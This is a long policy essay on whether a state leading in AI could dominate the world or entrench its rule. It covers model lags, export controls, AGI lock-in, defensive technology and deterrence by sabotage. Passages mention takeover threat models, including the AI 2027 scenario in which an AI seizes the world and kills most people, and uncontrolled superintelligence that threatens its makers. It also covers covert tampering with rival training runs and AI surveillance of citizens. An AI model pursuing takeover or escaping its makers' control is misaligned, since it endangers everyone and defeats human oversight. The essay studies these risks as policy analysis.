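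He concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted short-term losses, and made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a US-led alliance against authoritarian states is the most likely to try, though a small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try. He deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force, including a preventive attack.

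That omission matters, and so does the effort to stop the technology from spreading. A government can get richer without alarming anyone, but it could hardly hide a ban on selling its best AI and robots to most of the world, so other governments would have something to react to. It is less clear whether they would react strongly, since export bans are legal, familiar and much less frightening than military force.

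Davidson's essay also discusses resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could turn a temporary economic lead into a permanent one. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources. If it couldn't, expanding into space would preserve the imbalance but not increase it.

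### How far behind the followers are

The best public evidence on how long a lead in AI lasts is the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That lag is roughly how long a capability takes to reach every government with enough computers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open and closed models between January and May 2026 using an index that combines many tests. For each day, it measured how far back one had to go to find a time when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The lag averaged four months, up slightly from three months between 2023 and October 2025. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored about 152 on the index. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored about 159.

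Epoch's test for catching up is generous, because it counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is better with high statistical confidence. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because developers tune them to the public tests, and leading companies do not always release their best models. The true gap is therefore probably larger, but it would have to be several times larger to be comparable to the American lead in atomic weapons.

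Cyber capabilities matter more directly to a contest between states. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated multi-step attacks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. One of these simulations had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

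The gap between open and closed models may not keep narrowing. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps made in April 2026 by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. British and American government testers have since examined Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that it was the best open model yet at offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. The outlet suggested that the gap might be due to distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. This is plausible because a model trained this way can't learn much about skills that the original model refuses to show.

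Governments can also copy a leader's technology by stealing it. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while working with Chinese firms. A spy or hacker who stole a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would immediately end the leader's advantage in that model. In the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues (2024) listed 38 ways to steal weights and thought that protecting them from the most capable states would take years of further work.

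These lags all date from a period when followers could buy access to the leader's products and read much of its research. A government that wanted to keep its lead could restrict both. The lags are also measured in calendar time, so if research became ten times as fast, a four-month lag would represent more than three years of progress at the old speed.

When AI advances are copied quickly, it is harder for one state to dominate others, but it may be easier for a regime to entrench its rule at home. A regime that can download the best model from several months ago may already have much of what it needs to control its own citizens.

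### Blocking the spread

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls limit how many copies of a new model Chinese companies can run and how many experiments they can do, but they can't stop Chinese researchers from learning how the model works. In the 2025 figures that Segal reports, China's models were roughly four months behind those of the United States, and China had roughly a fifth of the computing power. A country in that position could run about a fifth as many AI workers. If AI does most research in the future, having fewer AI workers might matter more than the four-month lag in model quality.

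Davidson's argument requires a single-minded American effort to prevent diffusion, but the government has at least once put revenue ahead of that goal. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which was more powerful than the rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

The government went further in June 2026 by restricting access to models themselves. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter on 12 June ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including its foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official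 had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

The government was apparently concerned about misuse. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, and officials believed that someone had found a way around them. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The Commerce Department soon let selected organisations use Mythos again and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners.

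The episode shows that a leading state can cut foreigners off from its best AI overnight. But the attempt was hasty, so American customers lost access as well, and the controls lasted less than three weeks. A government that had prepared for years, with reliable checks on users' nationality and its own need for the models already met, could presumably keep such a ban in place for much longer, though it would still lose sales.

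### Whether AI research would speed itself up

Bostrom and Aschenbrenner both rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems improve their successors' software, and those successors then do the next round of research faster. Whether this loop would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

Economists and AI researchers often use a number, r, for how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. If AI did all the research and better software allowed proportionally more of it, progress would speed up when r was above 1 and slow down when r was below 1. For example, if the first doubling of efficiency took six months, the next three would take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months with an r of 2, but about 7.6, 9.5 and 12 months with an r of 0.75. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024)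 studied several kinds of software, and such estimates have come out both above and below 1, with wide margins of error.

Experiments may also be a bottleneck. AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas, which requires chips, and adding researchers doesn't add chips. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, an AI that did everything else instantly would finish it only five times as fast. Better researchers might need fewer or smaller experiments, but it's hard to say how much that would help.

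OpenAI's automated research intern and Anthropic's report that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research work both show AI taking on more of the job, but neither measures how much faster the research is going. People are also poor judges of that. In a 2025 randomised experiment by Becker and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them faster. Today's tools are much better, so the result is weak evidence about their effect now, but it is a good reason to treat impressions of a speed-up with caution.

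Measures of capability are less direct evidence, but more independent. The best score on Epoch's index rose from about 126 in March 2023 to 150 in August 2025, roughly 10 points a year. GPT-6 Astra then reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page on that model, a rate of about 16 points a year. Progress has clearly sped up. But Epoch dates the change to around April 2024, well before AI could do much research by itself, and the pace has been fairly steady since, whereas a strong feedback loop should make the pace keep rising. The loop might still start abruptly once AI can do the parts of research that now need people, because until then those people limit the speed of everything else.

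So the case for a decisive lead within months rests mainly on a mechanism that might begin to operate, and much less on the record so far. That makes the danger worth taking seriously, but probably not something to expect by default.

### Why a regime that had won could last

A state that outran all resistance would still have to keep its position, and past empires lost large territories they had conquered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove most of the reasons why regimes have ended. They think a dominant institution with AI systems that reliably pursued its goals could last for millions of years, and possibly trillions. They argue only that this would be feasible and don't estimate how likely anyone is to do it.

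The institution would first need to preserve its goals exactly. Written constitutions leave room for later generations to disagree about their meaning. An AI system that understood the founders' wishes in detail could be stored, and its successors could consult it about cases the founders never imagined. The error correction that Clare mentions could work by storing several copies of the data and using the version that most of them share. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies in many places would prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

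AI systems that keep learning might still change their values, as people do. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier, tested state. It could also have fresh copies of the original judge important decisions, giving them the evidence in different orders and checking whether they agreed. If some new idea kept changing the systems' values, a sufficiently cautious institution could stop anyone from investigating it. In an extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

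Their argument requires a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody has solved it. Finnveden and his co-authors think a ruler seeking permanence would face a relatively easy version, because AI of about human ability would be enough. A dominant ruler could also forbid competing systems and so use safe methods even if they were slow and expensive. They are less confident about this part of their case than about the parts on preserving information and defeating opponents.

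Keeping a human ruler alive, instead of handing power to an AI system, might do surprisingly little to entrench a regime. An analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if ageing were eliminated. That fits the historical record, in which revolts and coups also remove many dictators. Controlling the succession would help a regime most if it could also prevent rebellion.

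Constant surveillance would be one way to do so. Finnveden and colleagues consider having a loyal AI of human ability watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost almost $88,000, several times the world's average output per person. But in the past, computing has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. Another decade of such progress would bring the cost to between $300 and $15,000. Finnveden and colleagues also think much lighter surveillance would probably be enough.

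The institution wouldn't need all this at the beginning. It could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to develop ways of lasting for centuries. Entrenchment is therefore easier to start than talk of millions of years might suggest, and opponents have their best chance early on.

The strongest version of the argument assumes the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance worldwide. A regime that controlled only one country could preserve its goals, reset its AI systems and watch its citizens in the same ways, but it couldn't stop foreign governments from building AI as good as its own. It would have to deter them indefinitely or hope they continued to leave it alone.

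## The view that defensive technology could protect everyone else

If a lead in AI might grow faster than other countries can respond, they could try to protect themselves before anyone has such a lead, by spreading technology that makes countries, cities and individual people hard to attack. Nobody would have to spot a bid for domination in time or assemble a coalition against it, because the defences would already be in place.

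### Buterin's proposal

Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, set out this approach, which he calls d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands for several words, chiefly defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. "Differential" means that society should speed up protective technologies more than those that make attacks easier.

He divides defence into four kinds. Physical defence includes missile interceptors, but he thinks the most underrated part is infrastructure that keeps working when long supply chains fail. Biological defence covers air filtering, quick tests and vaccines that people can make locally. The other two kinds concern information, and he separates them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Almost everyone agrees that a hacker who empties somebody's account is an attacker, so stopping hackers is cyber defence.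 Info-defence is his term for tools that help people judge which claims are misleading, a question they often disagree about. His favourite example is Community Notes, a system on Twitter (now X) that adds a correction to a post only if users from across the political spectrum approve of the correction.

Buterin wants these defences decentralised because he fears that AI could give too much power to whoever controls them. In the past, even despots depended on local agents and could not watch everybody, so their subjects kept some freedom in practice. Buterin worries that AI could let an elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country. A single authority that ran all the defences would be well placed to take such control. He prefers protection like Switzerland's mountains, which helped a country with a weak central government survive among stronger neighbours. The open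 Eurasian steppes gave their inhabitants no such protection, and he regards their political history as the opposite of Switzerland's.

The follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025) argues that things go wrong if any one part of the proposal is missing. If technology spreads but still favours attackers, someone may offer to protect everyone else and then stay in charge permanently. If a central authority controls the defences, it may become the main danger. If countries try to stay safe by holding technology back, whichever cheats will get ahead.

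### Keeping up with the leader

Defences that work against today's weapons may be useless against a state with much better AI. Buterin answers that other people will have better AI too. He developed this argument in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one ending, an AI called Consensus-1 takes over the world and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

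Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this story while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though people have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease fourfold, quick warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction. A person with measles infects up to about 18 others where nobody is immune, so this would cut that number to about one, too low for an outbreak to grow. These figures are rough, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well alongside the others. But even defences half as good would make it harder for a state to coerce others by threatening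 them with a plague.

He also points out that defence doesn't have to be perfect. An attacker in a strong position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

Buterin names three preconditions for this. Local authorities that the leader doesn't control must run physical security. The leader must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. The leader must also not control information so thoroughly that people no longer want to defend themselves.

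He was writing mainly about an AI acting on its own, and the argument changes somewhat when the attacker is a government. The first precondition mostly holds already against external domination, because foreign countries have their own police and armies. It fails against internal entrenchment, because the ruler runs physical security. Strong local police forces might help a little in a federal country, but Lukas Finnveden, discussing the essay on the forum LessWrong, doubted that even the combined AI police forces of the United States could compete with its AI military.

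Kokotajlo replied to Buterin in the same discussion, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. He expects the leading AI companies to buy up, join with or crush their competitors, so the helpful second-strongest AI might not exist. If it did, he argues, its makers would have been racing just as hard, and other people would have little reason to trust it. He accepts that good defences could prevent a sudden knockout blow, but thinks a country that had them could still lose a war. For example, France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still be defeated by an army of robots built by the world's largest economies.

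The example of France exposes a gap in Buterin's case, which deals much more with germs, software and persuasion than with armies. Buterin had already accepted part of this criticism. He says defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants AI to spread widely enough to preserve a balance of power. Two years earlier, he had doubted that such a balance could last. Ethereum's developers had cut the share of the network that relied on one dominant program from over 70% to under 45%, but only through deliberate effort, and he feared that the strongest AI might improve itself and pull ahead too quickly for a similar effort to work.

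D/acc therefore doesn't remove the need to worry about the size of the lead. The current lag between open and closed models is probably short enough for his purposes, but it might not be if AI research sped up greatly.

### Building defences at great scale

The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed building defences on an enormous scale. He argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a well-prepared world need not be vulnerable to a hostile AI that appears later, even a very capable one. The defenders could use equally good AI to design security systems, and would have time to build them unopposed. The attacker would then have to gather resources in a world full of defences designed to stop it. In later essays Drexler applies similar reasoning to rival states. AI might let them design and manufacture defensive systems in quantities nobody could afford now, and help each state check what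 the others were building.

Defensive technology could ease what scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety and its neighbours usually feel less safe and arm as well. Short-range interceptors and border sensors should alarm the neighbours less than bombers would. Defences still might not be harmless, because a country that has both missiles and an excellent missile shield has less reason to fear retaliation and can attack more safely.

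Drexler's scheme depends even more than Buterin's on who gets to prepare. A coalition that built defenses for ten years before any state tried to dominate it could be in a very strong position. But the leader in AI could probably build fastest, and if it wanted to rule the others, it would have no reason to leave them alone while they prepared. It could share its shields with them, though they would then depend on it. Weaker states would do better to start preparing while they still have much of the world's industry. Davidson expects many of the new robots to be built outside the leading country, which would help them.

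### How much harder attack would have to be

Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the offence–defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If the ratio is 3, a country that spends $10 billion on defence can hold off any attacker that spends less than $30 billion.

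Suppose a state with 60% of world output attacks a country with 2%, and both spend the same share of their output on the war. The smaller country would need a ratio of 30 to survive alone, but a ratio of 1.5 would be enough if all the countries other than the attacker fought together, with 40% of world output between them. Better defences therefore make coalitions more useful, and even a fairly loose coalition greatly reduces how good the defences have to be.

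The balance can also shift as both sides spend more, even if nobody invents a new kind of weapon. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

Suppose, for example, that a program has ten flaws, and attackers get in if they find one that the defenders have not fixed. Each researcher on either side has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw.

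| Researchers on each side | Chance that attackers get in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 300 | 38% |
| 500 | 6% |

When attackers and defenders both search only a little for flaws, the attackers find few, but the defenders have usually missed those few. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attackers at first, but eventually the defenders find nearly every flaw and leave little to exploit. Even a much richer attacker then gains almost nothing. If 5,000 attackers faced 500 defenders, the attackers would still have about a 6% chance of getting in. A small state could therefore hold out against a far larger one, as long as it could afford 500 defenders.

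The example assumes that the program never changes and that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. In practice, companies keep adding code, and many users are slow to install fixes. Defense is also harder in a land war. An army large enough to cover its whole border leaves fewer gaps, but a big enough invader can still break through where there are none.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that the same pattern may help explain the effects of AI that scales up existing abilities. Using AI to hunt for software flaws is rather like hiring many more researchers on both sides. Buterin expects it to favour defenders eventually, because developers with good enough tools would find the flaws before releasing their software. He admits that in the short term, an attacker would find many flaws if no one else had such a tool.

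Clare accepts, in a note to his article for 80,000 Hours, that attackers might have the advantage during the transition even if AI eventually favours defence in cyberspace. In an ordinary conflict, countries can lose during a bad period and recover later. But a state trying to entrench its rule would need to win only once, so a few years of that advantage might be enough.

A partial shift towards defence might also leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when neither offence nor defence has a large advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and any wars are large. When offence is strong, war is likely but tends to be short and do little damage. But if the winner would then rule forever, states that fear permanent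 domination might reasonably prefer the intermediate balance, despite the heavier arming and larger wars.

### What counts as a defence against a state

Technology that stops burglars or ordinary hackers may do nothing against a government. To make domination harder, a defence has to meet four conditions:

1. It works against an attacker with a great deal of money, skill and time.
2. The weaker side can afford enough of it.
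3. It is in place before the crisis begins.
4. It does not depend on the would-be ruler for supplies, repairs or permission to use it.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together, since defenses that can stop a rich attacker are often expensive. Software is a partial exception, because a secure program, once written, costs almost nothing to copy.

Buterin's critics pressed him hardest on the third. Some of them expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that, which leaves little time to refit the world's buildings and computers. To gain time, he suggests in *d/acc* that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. In one version, every industrial AI chip would contain a lock that stopped it from working unless three international bodies all approved its use each week. They could only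 approve all the chips or none, so no army could get an exemption. This might work well against a runaway AI, but it would work less well against a state that made its own chips without the lock.

Defensive technology can fail people who depend on someone else to supply it. Buterin praises Starlink, a satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion. But in 2022 Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Although Starlink was affordable and hard to destroy, Ukraine could use it only where its owner agreed. Many countries likewise depend on American software and cloud services, which would be a serious weakness if the United States were the state seeking domination.

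Citizens resisting their own ruler have the most trouble meeting this last condition. They depend on shops, power lines and phone networks inside the ruler's territory, whereas foreign governments can find other suppliers or make the equipment themselves.

### If cheap attacks become too strong

Some critics think that AI will make attacks so easy and destructive that decentralised defence cannot succeed. Defenders have to cover every danger, because an attacker can pick whichever one they have neglected. A country that could handle one engineered pandemic might fail against two at once, and it may have no defence against a weapon that nobody has invented yet. Spreading AI widely would also increase the number of people who could build such weapons. If 1,000 groups could build one, and each had a 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one group did so that year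 would be about 63%. These critics conclude that one or two governments must get the strongest AI first and deny it to everyone else.

Buterin replies that the central authority may be the greater danger. An authority able to deny AI to the whole world would have close to a decisive strategic advantage, and everybody would have to trust its first leaders and all their successors. People would also find it hard to agree on who should have such power. In each of nine small online polls Buterin ran in 2023, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it, whether a company, a government or an international body. His respondents are not representative of the world's population, but governments would presumably find it even harder to agree.

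The critics' premise that offence generally beats defence in AI also doesn't imply that building up one dominant AI power is the only way forward. Kokotajlo accepts the premise but agrees with Buterin that there are other options. He wants countries to regulate the most advanced AI together, through a body with about as much control over the world as the UN Security Council. Buterin would accept a treaty restricting the most advanced AI hardware. Such agreements might fail, but a world government might fail too, with much worse consequences for everybody's freedom.

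A cheap weapon such as a plague can kill a population but cannot make it pay taxes or obey orders, so it is much more useful to a terrorist than to a conqueror. A small country that had one would be extremely dangerous to invade. Such weapons could therefore make the world both more dangerous and harder to rule. The critics are probably right that defence alone is not enough against some weapons, and governments will have to restrict who can make them. That requires controls on a few kinds of equipment and AI model, but it does not require one state to have power over all the others.

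### If the same tools protect a dictator

Another problem, Clare writes for 80,000 Hours, is that tools meant to protect individuals can also protect a totalitarian government. For example, good cyber security could stop other countries from disrupting a dangerous AI project by hacking it.

Enver Hoxha's communist government in Albania built well over 100,000 small concrete bunkers, mostly in the 1970s and early 1980s. They were scattered across the country and useless for attack, so they fit Buterin's description of defensive technology well. They were built to protect one of the most repressive governments in Europe. No foreign army ever attacked them, and the regime lost power in the early 1990s after protests at home.

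The problem is less serious for external domination, because a dictator's secure networks don't help him break into his neighbours' networks, which could be just as secure. If every country were hard to attack, dictators would keep their own countries but could not take anyone else's. Other states could no longer use sabotage to stop them, but would also have less need to.

This reply assumes that everyone gets the defences at about the same time. A leading state would probably secure its own data centres first, and for a while it could attack others without much fear of sabotage in return. Anyone who wants to use defensive technology against domination should therefore try to get it to weaker states early, even if the leading state could make better use of it.

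The people living under the dictator gain nothing from secure borders and may lose their best hope of outside help. They need different tools that help individuals more than they help governments. Private messaging is a plausible candidate, because dissidents usually need to hide from the police more than the police need to hide from them. Clare supports looking for such technologies, but he lists only a few and warns that their effects are very hard to predict. A ruler can also ban them or require manufacturers to give the police a way to read everything.

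## Whether rivals could detect and disable an AI programme in time

Countries that can neither match a leading AI programme nor protect themselves against it could still try to disable it, but they would have to act before it gave its owner the means to stop them. Scholars call this a preventive attack, meaning one that a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

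Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for this kind of resistance in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

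A state that builds superintelligence alone may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and the system may threaten everyone, including its makers, if it doesn't. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect. They don't need equally advanced AI to do so, because wrecking a project is usually easier than building one. A state that understood this would see little point in trying to build superintelligence alone.

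Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how a worried state might escalate. It would begin by spying to learn how far the rival had got. It might then covertly interfere with the training of a model, so that the model disappointed its makers without their knowing why. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then to bombs and missiles. The three authors think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

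They claim that the AI superpowers already face this threat from one another, but that governments would have to keep the situation stable. They propose that each government tell the others which projects would provoke an attack and what form it would take, and that data centres be built far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reveal only whether a rule has been broken, could calm unjustified fears. If all this worked, the leading states would advance at a similar pace and none would dare to rush ahead.

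Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence (about 70% likely, in Delaney's estimate). The second is that China, believing this, would attack and delay American AI development by at least six months (60%). The third is that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

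0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The first two figures alone multiply to 42%, so Delaney thinks it somewhat more likely than not that China would never seriously delay an American programme. Some of the cases without a serious delay are harmless, since China might stay calm because American AI was no threat to it. But for foreign resistance to justify Clare's 5% estimate, it would have to be almost certain to work, and a one-in-four chance that the whole mechanism works is far below that.

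### What a rival could see

The largest AI sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's list *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks xAI's Colossus 2 first among sites operating in September, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the average power use of three quarters of a million American homes. Satellites can photograph such a site's cooling equipment and power lines, and its owner has usually publicized it. A foreign government can therefore make a reasonable estimate of how much computing power a rival has.

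A rival can't see from above what a data centre's computers are doing. The building looks the same whether they are answering customers' questions or running automated research on a better AI. Improvements in algorithms are even harder to observe, because a new training method may consist of a few pages of code and need no new equipment. Inspectors have had more to look for in nuclear programmes, such as reactors, uranium and enrichment plants, which few other industries need. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss this problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They think AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and inspections close enough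 to tell them apart would expose military and commercial secrets.

Spies could fill part of the gap. Delaney doubts that American companies' security is good enough to keep China from following their technical progress, but he points out that knowing what a rival has built is much easier than predicting how it will affect the balance of power. Influential people in China also seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of language model will ever lead to superintelligence. China's leaders might therefore see no reason to attack an American project even if their spies had an accurate picture of it.

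Governments have both underestimated and overestimated weapons programmes. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb about four years later than it came. It missed most of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment effort in the 1980s, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over weapons that no longer existed.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a rival makes such a bid in 5% of years, and spies detect 90% of the real bids but wrongly report one in 10% of the other years. Over a thousand years, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three, but waiting for better evidence would sometimes mean acting too late.

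How much time rivals would have depends on the speed of the AI research. Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would probably give China time to respond. The danger of domination is greatest towards the faster end of that range, where detection is also hardest.

### Where the line would be

Nuclear deterrence mostly concerns an event that everyone would recognise, but the development of an AI system has no such moment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about AI that does AI research with little human help, because it could start the feedback loop on which a sudden lead would depend. Even this shift would happen gradually. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research, and it is not obvious that this share, or even 60%, should alarm a foreign government.

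A leader could exploit this by expanding a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), and Delaney draws on this and other replies to set out the case for the defence. One answer is that vague threats can also deter. No one knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably send more drones if it were sure that NATO countries would never shoot them down. Another is that states can show where their limits are by starting small. A minor cyberattack would show the leader that a rival was seriously worried, and leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

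Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, adds in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that a precise red line lets an opponent see how far it can safely go, whereas a vaguer warning might keep it from going that far.

These are decent answers for a contest that lasts for years. Russia and NATO have had many chances to learn how the other reacts to drones. But a final push for superintelligence might happen only once, and a leading state that ignored a small cyberattack might not get a second warning before it won. Vagueness also makes it easier for a frightened government to attack a project that would never have given anyone dominance.

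### Whether an attack would do enough

Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is credible. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The country in the lead could also put its most important computers underground or spread the training of one model over many sites.

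Spreading a programme across many sites protects it better from complete destruction than from delay. Suppose a state divides its computing power equally among ten sites, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of disabling each. The attacker would disable all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). On average, though, only one site would survive, and work that had used all ten would then take about ten times as long.

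Delaney notes that computing is still quite centralised, and that hardening it against attack would take the leader time and money while its rivals caught up. Subtle sabotage might also do more than cause delay. A military would hesitate to put a model in charge of weapons if it suspected that an enemy had tampered with the model, and the enemy might be able to create that suspicion just by claiming to have done it.

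How long a delay rivals need to cause depends on how far behind they are. In Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, the followers are roughly four months behind. If sabotage delays the leader by six months, a rival in that position ends up two months ahead. If the rival is two years behind, the leader still has an eighteen-month lead. Delays, like leads, also matter more when research is fast. An attack that seems weak by the standards of ordinary wars might therefore decide a close AI race, provided it came in time.

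Mazarr argues that a state able to reach superintelligence before its rival strikes could then prevent the strike. The threat of sabotage might therefore encourage the secret rush it was supposed to discourage.

### Whether retaliation would get out of hand

The threat of damage to its own AI programme might not deter a state from sabotaging a rival's. Mueller and two colleagues have compared such an exchange to trading a rook for a queen in chess, because a state that is losing the race has less to lose than its rival and would gladly see both programmes damaged. To deter sabotage, the leading state would therefore have to threaten something worse, and the threat of a wider war over a damaged data centre may not be believable.

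Threats of retaliation would do little to deter an attack if nobody could tell who had carried it out. An air raid on American data centres could hardly remain anonymous, but a cyberattack might. Mueller suggests that attacks small enough to conceal may also be too limited to achieve much. If so, an attacker would have to risk retaliation to gain a year rather than a few weeks.

Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because both sides had forces that would survive a first strike and could retaliate, so both could wait. Under MAIM, an attack works only if it comes early, and a government that waits may lose everything. Each side would watch the other's AI programme with near paranoia, and Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

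MAIM's supporters can reply that the attacks they envisage would do much less harm than nuclear ones. If a false alarm led only to a damaged training run, the two governments would have a good chance of calming down. This is reasonable for cyberattacks but less reassuring for missiles, particularly because the long-range missiles that could reach American data centres from China normally carry nuclear warheads, and the United States would have only minutes to guess what was on them.

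Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to make their societies harder to hurt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. Its aim is for the country to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, without trying to win it or slow it down. Both proposals would make war less likely if nobody was seeking domination. They would do less to stop a government that was, and resilience would make that government's programme harder to disable.

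### What specialists expect

Most of these specialists don't expect a preventive war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in which the prospect of AGI might tempt states to fight, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. A government would have to be convinced that a large shift in power was coming, that an attack would prevent it, and that the benefits would outweigh the losses. Leaders have seldom been sure of all three, even when they understood the weapons involved.

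They also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This weakens the case for relying on sabotage to protect weaker states. A state that already had AGI would probably know how much it was worth, would have better cyber weapons than anyone else, and would be attacking programmes smaller than its own. The United States did not attack rivals to preserve its nuclear monopoly, but a more ruthless government with AGI might.

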